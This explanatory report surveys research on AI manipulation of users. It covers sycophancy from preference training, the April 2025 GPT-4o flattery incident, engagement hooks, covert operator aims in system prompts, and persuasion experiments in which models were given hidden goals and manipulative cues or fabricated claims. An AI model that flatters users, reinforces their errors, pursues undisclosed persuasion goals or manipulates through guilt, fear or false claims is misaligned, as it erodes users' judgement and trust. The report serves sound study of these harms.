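The owner of the automatically optimised website is indifferent in this sense, so the criterion covers a case that the trickery account misses. It can also apply where there is no human manipulator, because an assessor can consider what a feature is for instead of what anyone intended. For example, a meditation app's reminders are not manipulative if the company chose them because they show users a reason to meditate, but identically worded reminders are manipulative if the company chose them to increase use of the app without caring whether they show users such a reason.

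Some of the hardest cases for this criterion are harmless. A father who gets a toddler into her coat by turning it into a race doesn't care whether the race reveals any reason to wear a coat. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children and that a great deal of ordinary selling is manipulative. His position is consistent because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, but it means that an assessor who finds manipulation can't conclude from that alone that anything bad has happened.

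Klenk also acknowledges a risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, since a language model may not aim to reveal reasons to anyone. Such a criterion would be useless for choosing between two products. He suggests comparing a system's actual reply with the one it would have given if it had aimed to reveal reasons to that user. A difference between the two replies would suggest indifference. The test requires some agreement about what the better reply looks like, which might be hard to reach when the subject is a family quarrel.

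Klenk objects to calling an influence manipulative whenever it meets any of the three criteria, because this combined definition would wrongly flag everything that any one of them wrongly flags, and because a remedy for one kind of manipulation may not work on another. A disclaimer, for example, might help with hidden influence but not with open pressure. An assessor can avoid both problems by applying the criteria separately and reporting where the results differ.

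### Four things to check in an AI system

Carroll and colleagues examine systems that manipulate people although nobody designed them to. They identify four axes that definitions of manipulation draw on (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and review how an assessor might check each one, but they don't settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence users if doing so would have increased its reward during training. An assessor can check for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram of the training set-up and looking for a path from the system's outputs, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. Assessors can't rely on the stated objective alone, because a model can also learn manipulation by imitating novels in its training text. Even a clear incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since the system may never have learned to act on it.

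Intent is harder to assess. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They add that this implies nothing about the system's moral status. Some proposed tests require knowing what the system expects to happen, which is often hard to extract from a language model. Testers can instead change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. For example, a tester could play a user who is unmoved by flattery. The assistant's behaviour would look planned if it switched to guilt and then to fear, always in favour of home care, and more like a habit if it kept flattering the user.

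Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them about this is unreliable, because they can be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to report influence. A possible substitute is to test how well they predict what the system will do. If Mara can predict that the assistant will praise any message she drafts, the praise is less likely to mislead her.

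Harm, too, must be judged against a baseline. The user's starting point alone is a poor baseline because people change anyway, often for the better. Someone who reads the news, for instance, should end the week with different beliefs. Researchers have tried to estimate how users would have changed without the system, but the answer depends on what those users would have used instead. Researchers must also decide which changes are bad, since users sometimes want their beliefs changed, as when a student asks a tutoring program to help her understand algebra.

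Leaving out any of these properties has a drawback. Without intent, for example, a definition would cover a system that behaved manipulatively once, by accident, while trying out random actions in training. But requiring all of them can be too strict. *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (Ienca, 2023) counts influence as manipulation only if it involves intentionality, a lack of transparency, a violation of autonomy and an asymmetry of outcome between the two sides. By this definition, an assistant that flatters its users because raters happened to score flattering replies highly would probably not be manipulating them, even if it impaired their judgement.

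### When the system may have no intentions

If an assistant has no intentions of its own, Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, suggests attributing intent to it based on what the designers wanted, what the product is for or what the user wanted. Another option is to consider what the company could have foreseen instead of intent. Courts have been reluctant to treat AI as an agent. Krook notes that courts and patent offices in Europe and the United States have refused to recognise an AI as an inventor, and that a British ruling called it a "highly sophisticated tool".

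A product's description can be evidence of its designers' intentions. Replika's makers promised in an app store that users could form "an actual emotional connection" with the companion chatbot. Krook takes this as a sign that they directly intended such connections. That seems fair, but designers can intend people to become attached without intending to manipulate them.

Krook also draws on the legal idea of indirect intent, following work by Hal Ashton. In Jeremy Bentham's example, a hunter shoots at a deer knowing that he is likely to hit King William II. Although he is aiming at the deer, he indirectly intends to kill the king. If designers want only to make an assistant warm, but know that this will keep lonely people talking to it for hours, they indirectly intend that effect too.

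Foreseeability is most useful when nobody intended the result. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which reportedly reinforced his despair about the climate. His widow believes he would still be alive without the chatbot. Krook calls this an almost textbook example of AI manipulation, though his account contains no evidence that anyone intended it. A developer might still have foreseen that mirroring a user's mood could make a despairing person worse.

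An assessor can often use internal tests and earlier complaints to show that a company could have foreseen an effect. Such evidence is easier to find than proof of a motive, and it helps show whether the company is responsible. But it doesn't show that the effect was manipulation, since a company can also foresee that an honest assistant will sometimes upset people.

### Process harm and outcome harm

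Akbulut and colleagues apply the distinction between process harm and outcome harm to manipulation, building on a 2024 taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate, but that it may not lead to outcome harm. They add that other considerations may outweigh the process harm.

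If the assistant was playing on Mara's guilt when it said her mother would feel abandoned, that was a process harm, even if Mara ignored it. If she cancelled her visit to the care home and it was the best available option, there was outcome harm too. If the home was dreadful, there was probably no outcome harm, but the assistant would still have wronged her.

One practical advantage of studying the process is that a developer can observe a model's behaviour before releasing it. The EU's AI Act focuses on outcomes instead, since its ban requires significant harm or the likelihood of it. In their 2026 experiment, Akbulut and colleagues estimated process harm by counting how often a model's replies contained any of eight cues:

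- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or treating them as outsiders
- making someone doubt her surroundings
- making someone doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers measured outcome harm by changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. They call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments might have caused some of the change.

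Two years earlier, Klenk had identified a weakness in counting cues. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" might be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and you can't tell which from the words alone. A high count is therefore a reason to investigate the replies, but it isn't enough to show that they were manipulative.

### Four replies, judged by each criterion

The first reply is Klenk's example of a health assistant that reads a user's purchase history and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". In the second, Mara plans to arrange everything without consulting her brother and then tell him by text, and her assistant calls this thoughtful and brave. In the third, an assistant gives her facts that are all accurate and all favour home care, because its operator has secretly told it to promote home care. In the fourth, an assistant warns Mara that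 her mother could lie on the floor for hours if she falls at night with nobody there, which frightens Mara.

| Reply | Hidden influence | Inducing a mistake | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open shaming over a meal | Disputed: the shaming is open, but its purpose may not be | Yes: hardly any meal deserves shame | Disputed: it states no reason, but may be meant to draw attention to one |
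| Sincere-sounding praise for a bad plan | Disputed: she can see the praise but not what produced it | Yes, if she believes it | Yes, if good and bad plans get the same praise |
| True but one-sided facts, undisclosed aim | Yes: she doesn't know about the aim | Disputed: the facts are true, but the overall picture may be false | Disputed: the facts are real reasons, but perhaps chosen only because they work |
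| Frank, frightening warning | No | No, if the fear fits the danger | Disputed: vivid wording can inform or merely alarm |

The column on mistakes does not show whether anyone intended them. If manipulation requires an intended mistake, each "yes" in that column is provisional until someone identifies a person who intended the mistake or finds a good reason to attribute that intention to someone.

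For the shaming reply, the assessor should find out what the user knew. If she signed up for a strict coach and gave it access to her purchases, nothing important was hidden. If the company was using shame to sell her a diet plan, its purpose was hidden even though the shaming was not. Records of how the company chose the wording would help show whether it was indifferent to giving her reasons. If it tested the rebuke against a message explaining how much salt the meal contained, and kept the rebuke only because it reduced orders more, that would be good evidence of indifference.

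The praise is easier to test. An assessor can submit Mara's plan, an obviously worse one and a good one, and see whether the assistant praises all three. The assessor can also ask Mara to rate her plan before and after the reply to see whether the praise misled her, but would need a control group to rule out other causes. To decide whether the influence was hidden, the assessor could tell her how often the assistant praises bad plans. If she is surprised and thinks less of the compliment, she had relied on a false assumption about it. The case for hidden influence is much weaker if she says she already knew the assistant praises everyone.

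To assess the one-sided facts, the assessor should show Mara what the assistant left out, such as the cost of night care or her brother's reasons for preferring a home. If she then changes her mind, the selection probably gave her a false picture. If she doesn't, the omissions may have made no difference, although the operator still concealed its aim. The dispute about indifference is harder to settle, because Klenk's definition concerns reasons for the choice the influencer wants. These facts reveal reasons for home care, so someone could reveal reasons as it requires while hiding every reason against that choice. The assessor could test the assistant on a family for whom home care is plainly unsuitable. If it turned to weak or emotional appeals once it had no good reasons left, it was probably using whatever worked.

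The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists heightening someone's fear among the tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. The warning about falls may still be legitimate, because a person can become more afraid by understanding a danger better. The relevant evidence is how likely Mara's mother is to fall, how long help would take to arrive, and whether Mara's fear is in proportion to both. If a calmer message would have informed Mara just as well, and the developer chose the frightening one because it kept users talking, the verdict on indifference would change.

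Counting the eight cues could give quite different results for these replies. A strict count might include the shaming as an appeal to guilt and the warning as an appeal to fear, but it could easily leave out the praise and the one-sided facts, because neither flattery nor selective omission is on the list.

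## Finding what in an AI system pushes on its users

Suppose the assistant praises Mara's plan to arrange home care without consulting her brother. The praise could have several sources. Raters may have rewarded encouragement during preference training. The company may have tuned the assistant to keep people using it. The operator may have told it to be supportive, or to promote home care. Or the product's design may have shaped the reply, for example by giving the model a stored note about Mara's guilt. The remedy depends on the source. Mara can delete a note, but only the developer can retrain the model. An assessor can do much of this tracing from documents, the assistant's replies and the company's data before testing any people.

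### Pleasing a user and changing a user

In a made-up example, Mara wrongly believes that care homes ban evening visits. The assistant can correct her or agree, and she then rates its reply from 0 to 1. If it agrees, she grows attached to the error, so she is especially pleased when it agrees again on the next turn.

| Reply | Approval now | Approval next turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the error | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
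| Agree with the error | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

A system trained only on the first turn corrects the user, because correcting scores 0.65 and agreeing scores 0.60. Training on both turns makes it agree instead, because agreeing then totals 1.50 and correcting totals 1.25. Agreeing scores higher whenever the second turn has more than a sixth of the first turn's weight.

Training rewarded both systems for Mara's approval. The one-turn system corrects her only because she slightly prefers correction, and it would flatter her if she preferred agreement. Either way, it caters to preferences she already had, whereas the two-turn system gets more reward by changing them. Finding that an assistant flatters people therefore doesn't establish that it has an incentive to change their preferences.

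Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this distinction precise in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A training objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every way of scoring best on it makes her standards of evaluation develop differently than if the system did nothing. The two-turn objective meets this definition if Mara would not have become attached to the error on her own. The definition also covers good influence, such as a correction that leaves her more eager to check facts.

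In a causal diagram, the path runs from the first reply to Mara's attachment, then to her second rating, and then to the reward. If training counts only the first rating, the second rating doesn't affect the reward, so her attachment doesn't increase it.

Training on single turns does not fully solve the problem. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so a confident tone can change her mind before she gives her first rating. Short horizons can also hide later harms. A feed that maximises the next click will choose clickbait, even if users later lose trust in it, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Judging everything by what the user wanted at the start is also unsafe. If Mara began by wanting only to defeat her brother, a system judged by that goal would keep helping her pursue it after she might otherwise have softened. The 2024 paper compares eight objectives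 and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best policy.

### How training produces agreement

Research in 2022 and 2023 showed that chatbots echo users' opinions and that human raters often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply. Many researchers concluded that preference training was the main cause, but the evidence from 2026 is more mixed.

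Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes sycophancy worse. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose β is 1, replies that agree with a false belief have a reward of 1, and corrections have a reward of 0. The multiplier for agreement is then about 2.7. In percentage points, agreement rises most where the model was already wavering. A model that used to agree half the time will now agree 73% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will still do so less than 3% of the time.

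To measure how often agreement earns a higher reward, the researchers took factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models, which imitate human raters. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. So the same method can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the rewards.

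*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three public sets of human ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. When users made false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, which could include Mara's claims about her brother, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. An assessor should therefore ask who rated the replies and what the company told them to look for.

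When a model rates replies, its marking criteria matter too. The Meta researchers asked a model to write criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each quality. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the criteria emphasised the quality and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The researchers had chosen 20 qualities they expected to cause problems, while 20 random ones had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that kindly worded criteria can encourage sycophancy, but not how often they do.

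Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. After learning to imitate example replies, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of their final sycophancy score on every test. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Larger commercial models may behave differently. Human ratings could still be an indirect cause, because bigger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example replies.

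These results are compatible because preference training amplifies sycophancy where the rewards favour it, but a model can also learn the habit earlier from examples. A company's statement that it used human feedback is therefore weak evidence of whether its assistant is sycophantic. Test results from before and after each training stage would be much better evidence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

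OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how the model used recent data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The explanation is plausible, but the post reports no experiment that separates the changes' effects.

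Most of the tests before launch had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the new version because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because people often approve of a model that flatters them.

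Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when users liked the model, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to announce even subtle updates. Because these were only commitments, an assessor today should ask for the test results.

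An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. As the two-turn example shows, this could discourage flattery if people tire of it, or reward the assistant for encouraging users' errors if they become attached to them. Much depends on how the company measures satisfaction. It would be safer to ask Mara, a month after she stopped using the assistant, whether its advice had been good than to count how often she came back.

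### How much current models agree with users

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared how ten models newer than GPT-4o responded to descriptions of personal and workplace conflicts. Average sycophancy scores were generally low to moderate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, and the highest scorers included Doubao Seed 1.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1. Many models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about workplace ones.

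Sycophancy can also involve giving one-sided information. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that, on average, 62% of the considerations a chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning. When the researchers changed which way the user's opening message leaned, the chatbot's first reply became 23.4 percentage points more likely to raise considerations on that side, so users usually leaning the right way would not fully explain the imbalance. In Mara's case, an assessor could send the assistant the same facts twice, once as a daughter who wants home care and once as a son who prefers a care home, and compare the arguments each receives.

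Companies can also measure their models in real use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, after the company used training data on that subject. An automatic classifier identified the sycophancy, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. The improvement still suggests that developers can reduce the problem considerably.

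### Tuning for longer use

A company can also gain when people use its product more. If advertising pays for the assistant, every extra evening Mara spends discussing her quarrel with it may bring in money. If she pays a flat monthly fee, longer conversations use more of the company's computing power, but the company still gains if she renews. Neither business model shows that the company sacrificed her interests, since people also return to products that help them.

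*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) explains how optimising for use can go wrong on social media. Clicks and views mostly record fast, emotional reactions, so an algorithm that learns from them can predict what people will do without serving what they would want on reflection. People's responses to what the algorithm shows them then become new training data. The argument is about feeds, and an assistant trained on ratings or correct answers learns from different signals. It applies more directly to an assistant rewarded for long or frequent conversations.

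A model can come to have this effect without anyone training it for longer use. A company that tried ten versions and kept the one people used most would still be selecting for use. OpenAI's 2025 account lists usage patterns among the measures the company considers when it tests an update on some of its users, though this doesn't show that OpenAI rewarded the model for longer conversations. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 work on manipulation describes a similar risk in recommender systems, where repeated retraining and adjustment may favour whatever raises profits.

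An assessor can look for signs of this in the replies. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) lists "engagement hooks", including cliffhangers, unresolved threads, guilt about the user's absence and invitations to report back. One "let me know how it goes with your brother" may be ordinary politeness, but it would be more suspicious if the assistant ended most conversations this way, even when Mara had only asked for a phone number. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who used chatbots for emotional support described "glazing", their word for flattering replies, and one saw it as a trick to drive engagement. Users can recognise flattery, but they have little way of knowing why a company allows it.

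### Undisclosed instructions and commercial aims

A company may benefit from sycophancy even if agreement itself earns no reward. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised to users who don't know how reliable it is on their subject. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers, because users are less likely to check an answer close to what they already think. If users check all answers at the same rate, the best policy is instead to exaggerate, pushing answers away from what users believe. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that any company reasons this way, but it gives assessors a reason to test answers that users would rarely check.

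Operators can influence users more directly through the system prompt, which OpenAI used for its emergency fix in April 2025. An assessor who can't obtain the prompt can compare the consumer app with the developer interface, which gives access to the model without the app's usual instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) did this with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the same 1,000 prompts in each condition. It found that social sycophancy, or protecting the user's self-image too much, differed between the app and the developer interface. Tests through the developer interface may therefore misjudge the product Mara uses. A difference doesn't prove that the operator gave a harmful instruction, because the app may also use other settings or a different version of the model.

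Detecting a commercial aim requires a more specific test. The assessor could repeatedly ask both versions of the assistant to compare home care with a care home for the same invented family. If only the app regularly recommended one company's services, the assessor would then request the system prompt and any contract with that company.

### Memory, human-like speech and suggested questions

CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes several design features that can strengthen an influence without determining its direction. Suggested follow-up questions make it easier to continue, so Mara may accept an offer to draft a message she would otherwise have thought about first. Phrases such as "I think" and "I am here for you" make an assistant seem more human and can increase trust, and speech strengthens the effect. People respond socially to such cues even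 when they know they are talking to a machine. CFG draws these points from research on several kinds of system, so they justify inspecting a feature but don't prove that it harmed anyone.

The evidence on memory is stronger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed directly by a message designed to invite inappropriate agreement. When the profile described the message's author, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Every model became more sycophantic, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so extra text alone did not cause the increase. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

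This test was deliberately demanding, and ordinary memory notes may be sparse or irrelevant. In 2025 OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The newer findings don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use, but they are a good reason to test every assistant with memory on and off.

### Tracing the source of a reply

| Suspected source | What documents might show | What tests of the assistant might show | What company data might show |
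|---|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards pleasing replies | Who rated replies, and by what criteria | Whether it agrees with users who hold opposite views | Sycophancy after each training stage |
| Tuning for longer use | Launch criteria and staff targets | Hooks after it has finished a task | Which versions the company rejected, and why |
| Instructions or commercial aims | System prompts and sponsorship contracts | Differences between the app and the developer interface | When the prompt changed, and what happened next |
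| Design features | Plans for memory, voice and suggestions | Differences when a feature is on or off | Which notes the software supplied for a reply |

For Mara, the assessor could submit her plan in four conditions: with neither her stored notes nor the app's system prompt, with only the notes, with only the prompt, and with both. Each condition needs perhaps 100 replies, because an assistant can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose the assistant praises the plan in 20% of replies with neither, 25% with either one alone, and 60% with both. Someone who tested each feature separately would find little effect, much as OpenAI did with the separate changes to GPT-4o.

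These tests cannot recreate a version that the developer has withdrawn. To study one, the assessor needs records from the time, and the company has reasons not to share them. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that publishing proof of manipulation would probably hurt the company that supplied the data. CFG argues that new rules for AI should require companies to give independent researchers access from the start. Without such access, an assessor can often show that an assistant behaves badly but not which decision inside the company caused it.

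An incentive without matching behaviour is even weaker evidence. In the two-turn example, a system that never tried agreeing during training would never receive the approval of 0.90, so it could not learn from it. Limited data or too little training could also prevent a system from learning the behaviour. A system with little power over its users would also gain little from trying to change them. The evidence is much stronger if the assistant encourages Mara's errors, and does so more when her later approval counts towards its reward. She may still have ignored everything it said, so an assessor also needs experiments with people.

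## Testing whether conversations change what users believe

Suppose Mara rated home care at 60 out of 100 before she first used the assistant, and at 85 three months later. Researchers could run a randomised experiment on people like her to estimate how much of that rise to attribute to an assistant. Their estimate would depend on what they gave the control group, what they measured, how long they waited and whom they recruited.

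### How the design shapes the answer

Several of the largest experiments come from Kobi Hackenburg and others at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved British adults' political opinions 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than a 200-word message from the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive, which implies that it moved opinions by about 10 points in total and the message by about 7. The measured effect of the conversation therefore depends on the comparison, falling from about 10 points against no persuasion to about 3 against the message.

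Some studies have the control group chat about a neutral subject, so that both groups spend time with a chatbot. Comparing these groups doesn't separate the effect of a one-sided conversation from the effect of learning more about the issue. To study Mara's case, researchers would need another group whose assistant set out both sides of the home-care question.

Most researchers ask people for their opinions before and after the conversation. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a belief switch, in which someone abandons her initial position, from a belief shift, in which she becomes more or less convinced of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, moving from 49 to 51 counts as a switch even though the person's view has hardly changed. A study that counted only switches would miss a much larger move from 5 to 45, and it would miss a user like Mara, who became surer of what she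 already thought.

Opinions are also an unreliable guide to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, people who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted about a neutral topic. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 conditions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest relationship.

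The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among people who didn't. Mara wanted home care from the start, so an assistant might barely change her opinion and still get her to send her brother an ultimatum.

Effects on opinion also fade. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so an effect of 10 points would shrink to about 4. The fading might not help someone who acted on her new opinion in the first week. Participants had only one or two conversations, and it is unclear what happens when someone returns to the same subject most evenings.

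Most of these studies recruit volunteers online and pay them. Paid volunteers may sit through a long political argument they would otherwise abandon, so the effects could be smaller in ordinary life. The effects could be larger for Mara, since she chose the subject and cares about it. But she also knows her family, so she may be harder to sway about her brother than about a policy she has barely considered.

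### A chatbot compared with one-sided information cards

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in two conditions. In both, the system prompt gave the model a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy. In one condition, the prompt also instructed the model to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear. In the other, it instead instructed the model not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The control group turned over information cards, which also favoured one side.

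In the policy experiments, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, then read the cards or exchanged at least five messages with the model, and rated it again. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus payment. Finance participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a real bonus on their strategy. Health participants chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and charities, and debriefed everyone afterwards.

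The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose 30% of an assistant's users change sides, compared with 20% of a control group. The users' odds of changing sides are 30 to 70 and the control group's are 20 to 80, so the odds ratio is (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80), or 1.71. But the share who change sides is 10 percentage points higher among users, which is an increase of 50%, not 71%. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common than in the control group.

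The table below gives percentages calculated from the study's raw counts, with odds ratios against the cards in brackets. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the side opposite the one the model or cards favoured. "Became much surer" covers people who began neutral or on the favoured side, and counts those who moved at least halfway from their first score to the end of the scale. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

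| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: became much surer | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 12% | 15% (1.25*) | 15% (1.25*) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: became much surer | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
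| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% (0.79*) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: became much surer | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04*) |

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. The two versions had similar effects on beliefs, and the difference in how many participants changed sides (49% versus 46%) was not statistically significant.

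That finding may not hold for other topics. In the health experiments, the model instructed to manipulate changed significantly more people's preferences than the other version did, and in finance it made significantly more people much surer. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the cues explain these differences. The counts are also uncertain, because the AI judge that made them classified 94.8% of clear examples correctly but matched human labels on only 57.3% of a deliberately difficult set.

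Which cues the model uses may matter more than how many. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting.

On health, the model with only a covert goal went against the general pattern. After talking to it, 50% of people were much surer of their preference, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. The health cards may have been unusually good, since they took the form of reviews from other users and worked better than the policy and finance cards. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less helpful on health than on other subjects, possibly because of its built-in safeguards. Results varied by country too, with Indian participants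 differing from British and American ones on most measures.

Every chatbot in these experiments with people was trying to persuade them, so the results don't separate the effect of a covert goal from the effect of being able to ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have engaged more deeply with the technical details of the funds by discussing them than by reading cards. If so, better understanding could explain some of the large finance effect.

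### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies by instructing models to use them. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, moved opinions less than the instruction to be persuasive did.

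Telling the model about a participant's attitudes or background, or training it on such information, added 0.43 points on average, much less than many people had feared. But none of this resembles what Mara confided over three months, and other findings on tailoring conflict. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The Hackenburg experiments may have found an advantage for conversation because they were large enough to detect a 3-point difference between a conversation and a message.

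Training for persuasion also worked. The researchers built a model that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This increased the persuasive effect of the open-source models they tested by 2.32 points. Like the self-optimising website in Klenk's example, the method selects replies only for their effect.

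These gains came with lower accuracy. Across all the conversations, the researchers' automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, and 78% when it was given other prompts. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. However, the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

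Skilled humans can't keep up with this volume of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching.

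Persuasion through facts isn't necessarily rational persuasion, because users may not be able to check the facts. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when asked for evidence, and the conversations in that study lasted nine minutes on average. Few people could check that many claims in that time, especially if a third of them might be wrong. A user who asked for sources and looked them up later would be in a much better position.

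People may also argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself either as a person or as an AI. Participants changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. They mostly listened, apparently because they thought it couldn't be persuaded, whereas participants who thought they were talking to a person argued more and came up with new reasons for their own view. This difference in persuasion shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, and it disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer. So telling users that they are talking to an AI may not protect them, and could even make them less critical.

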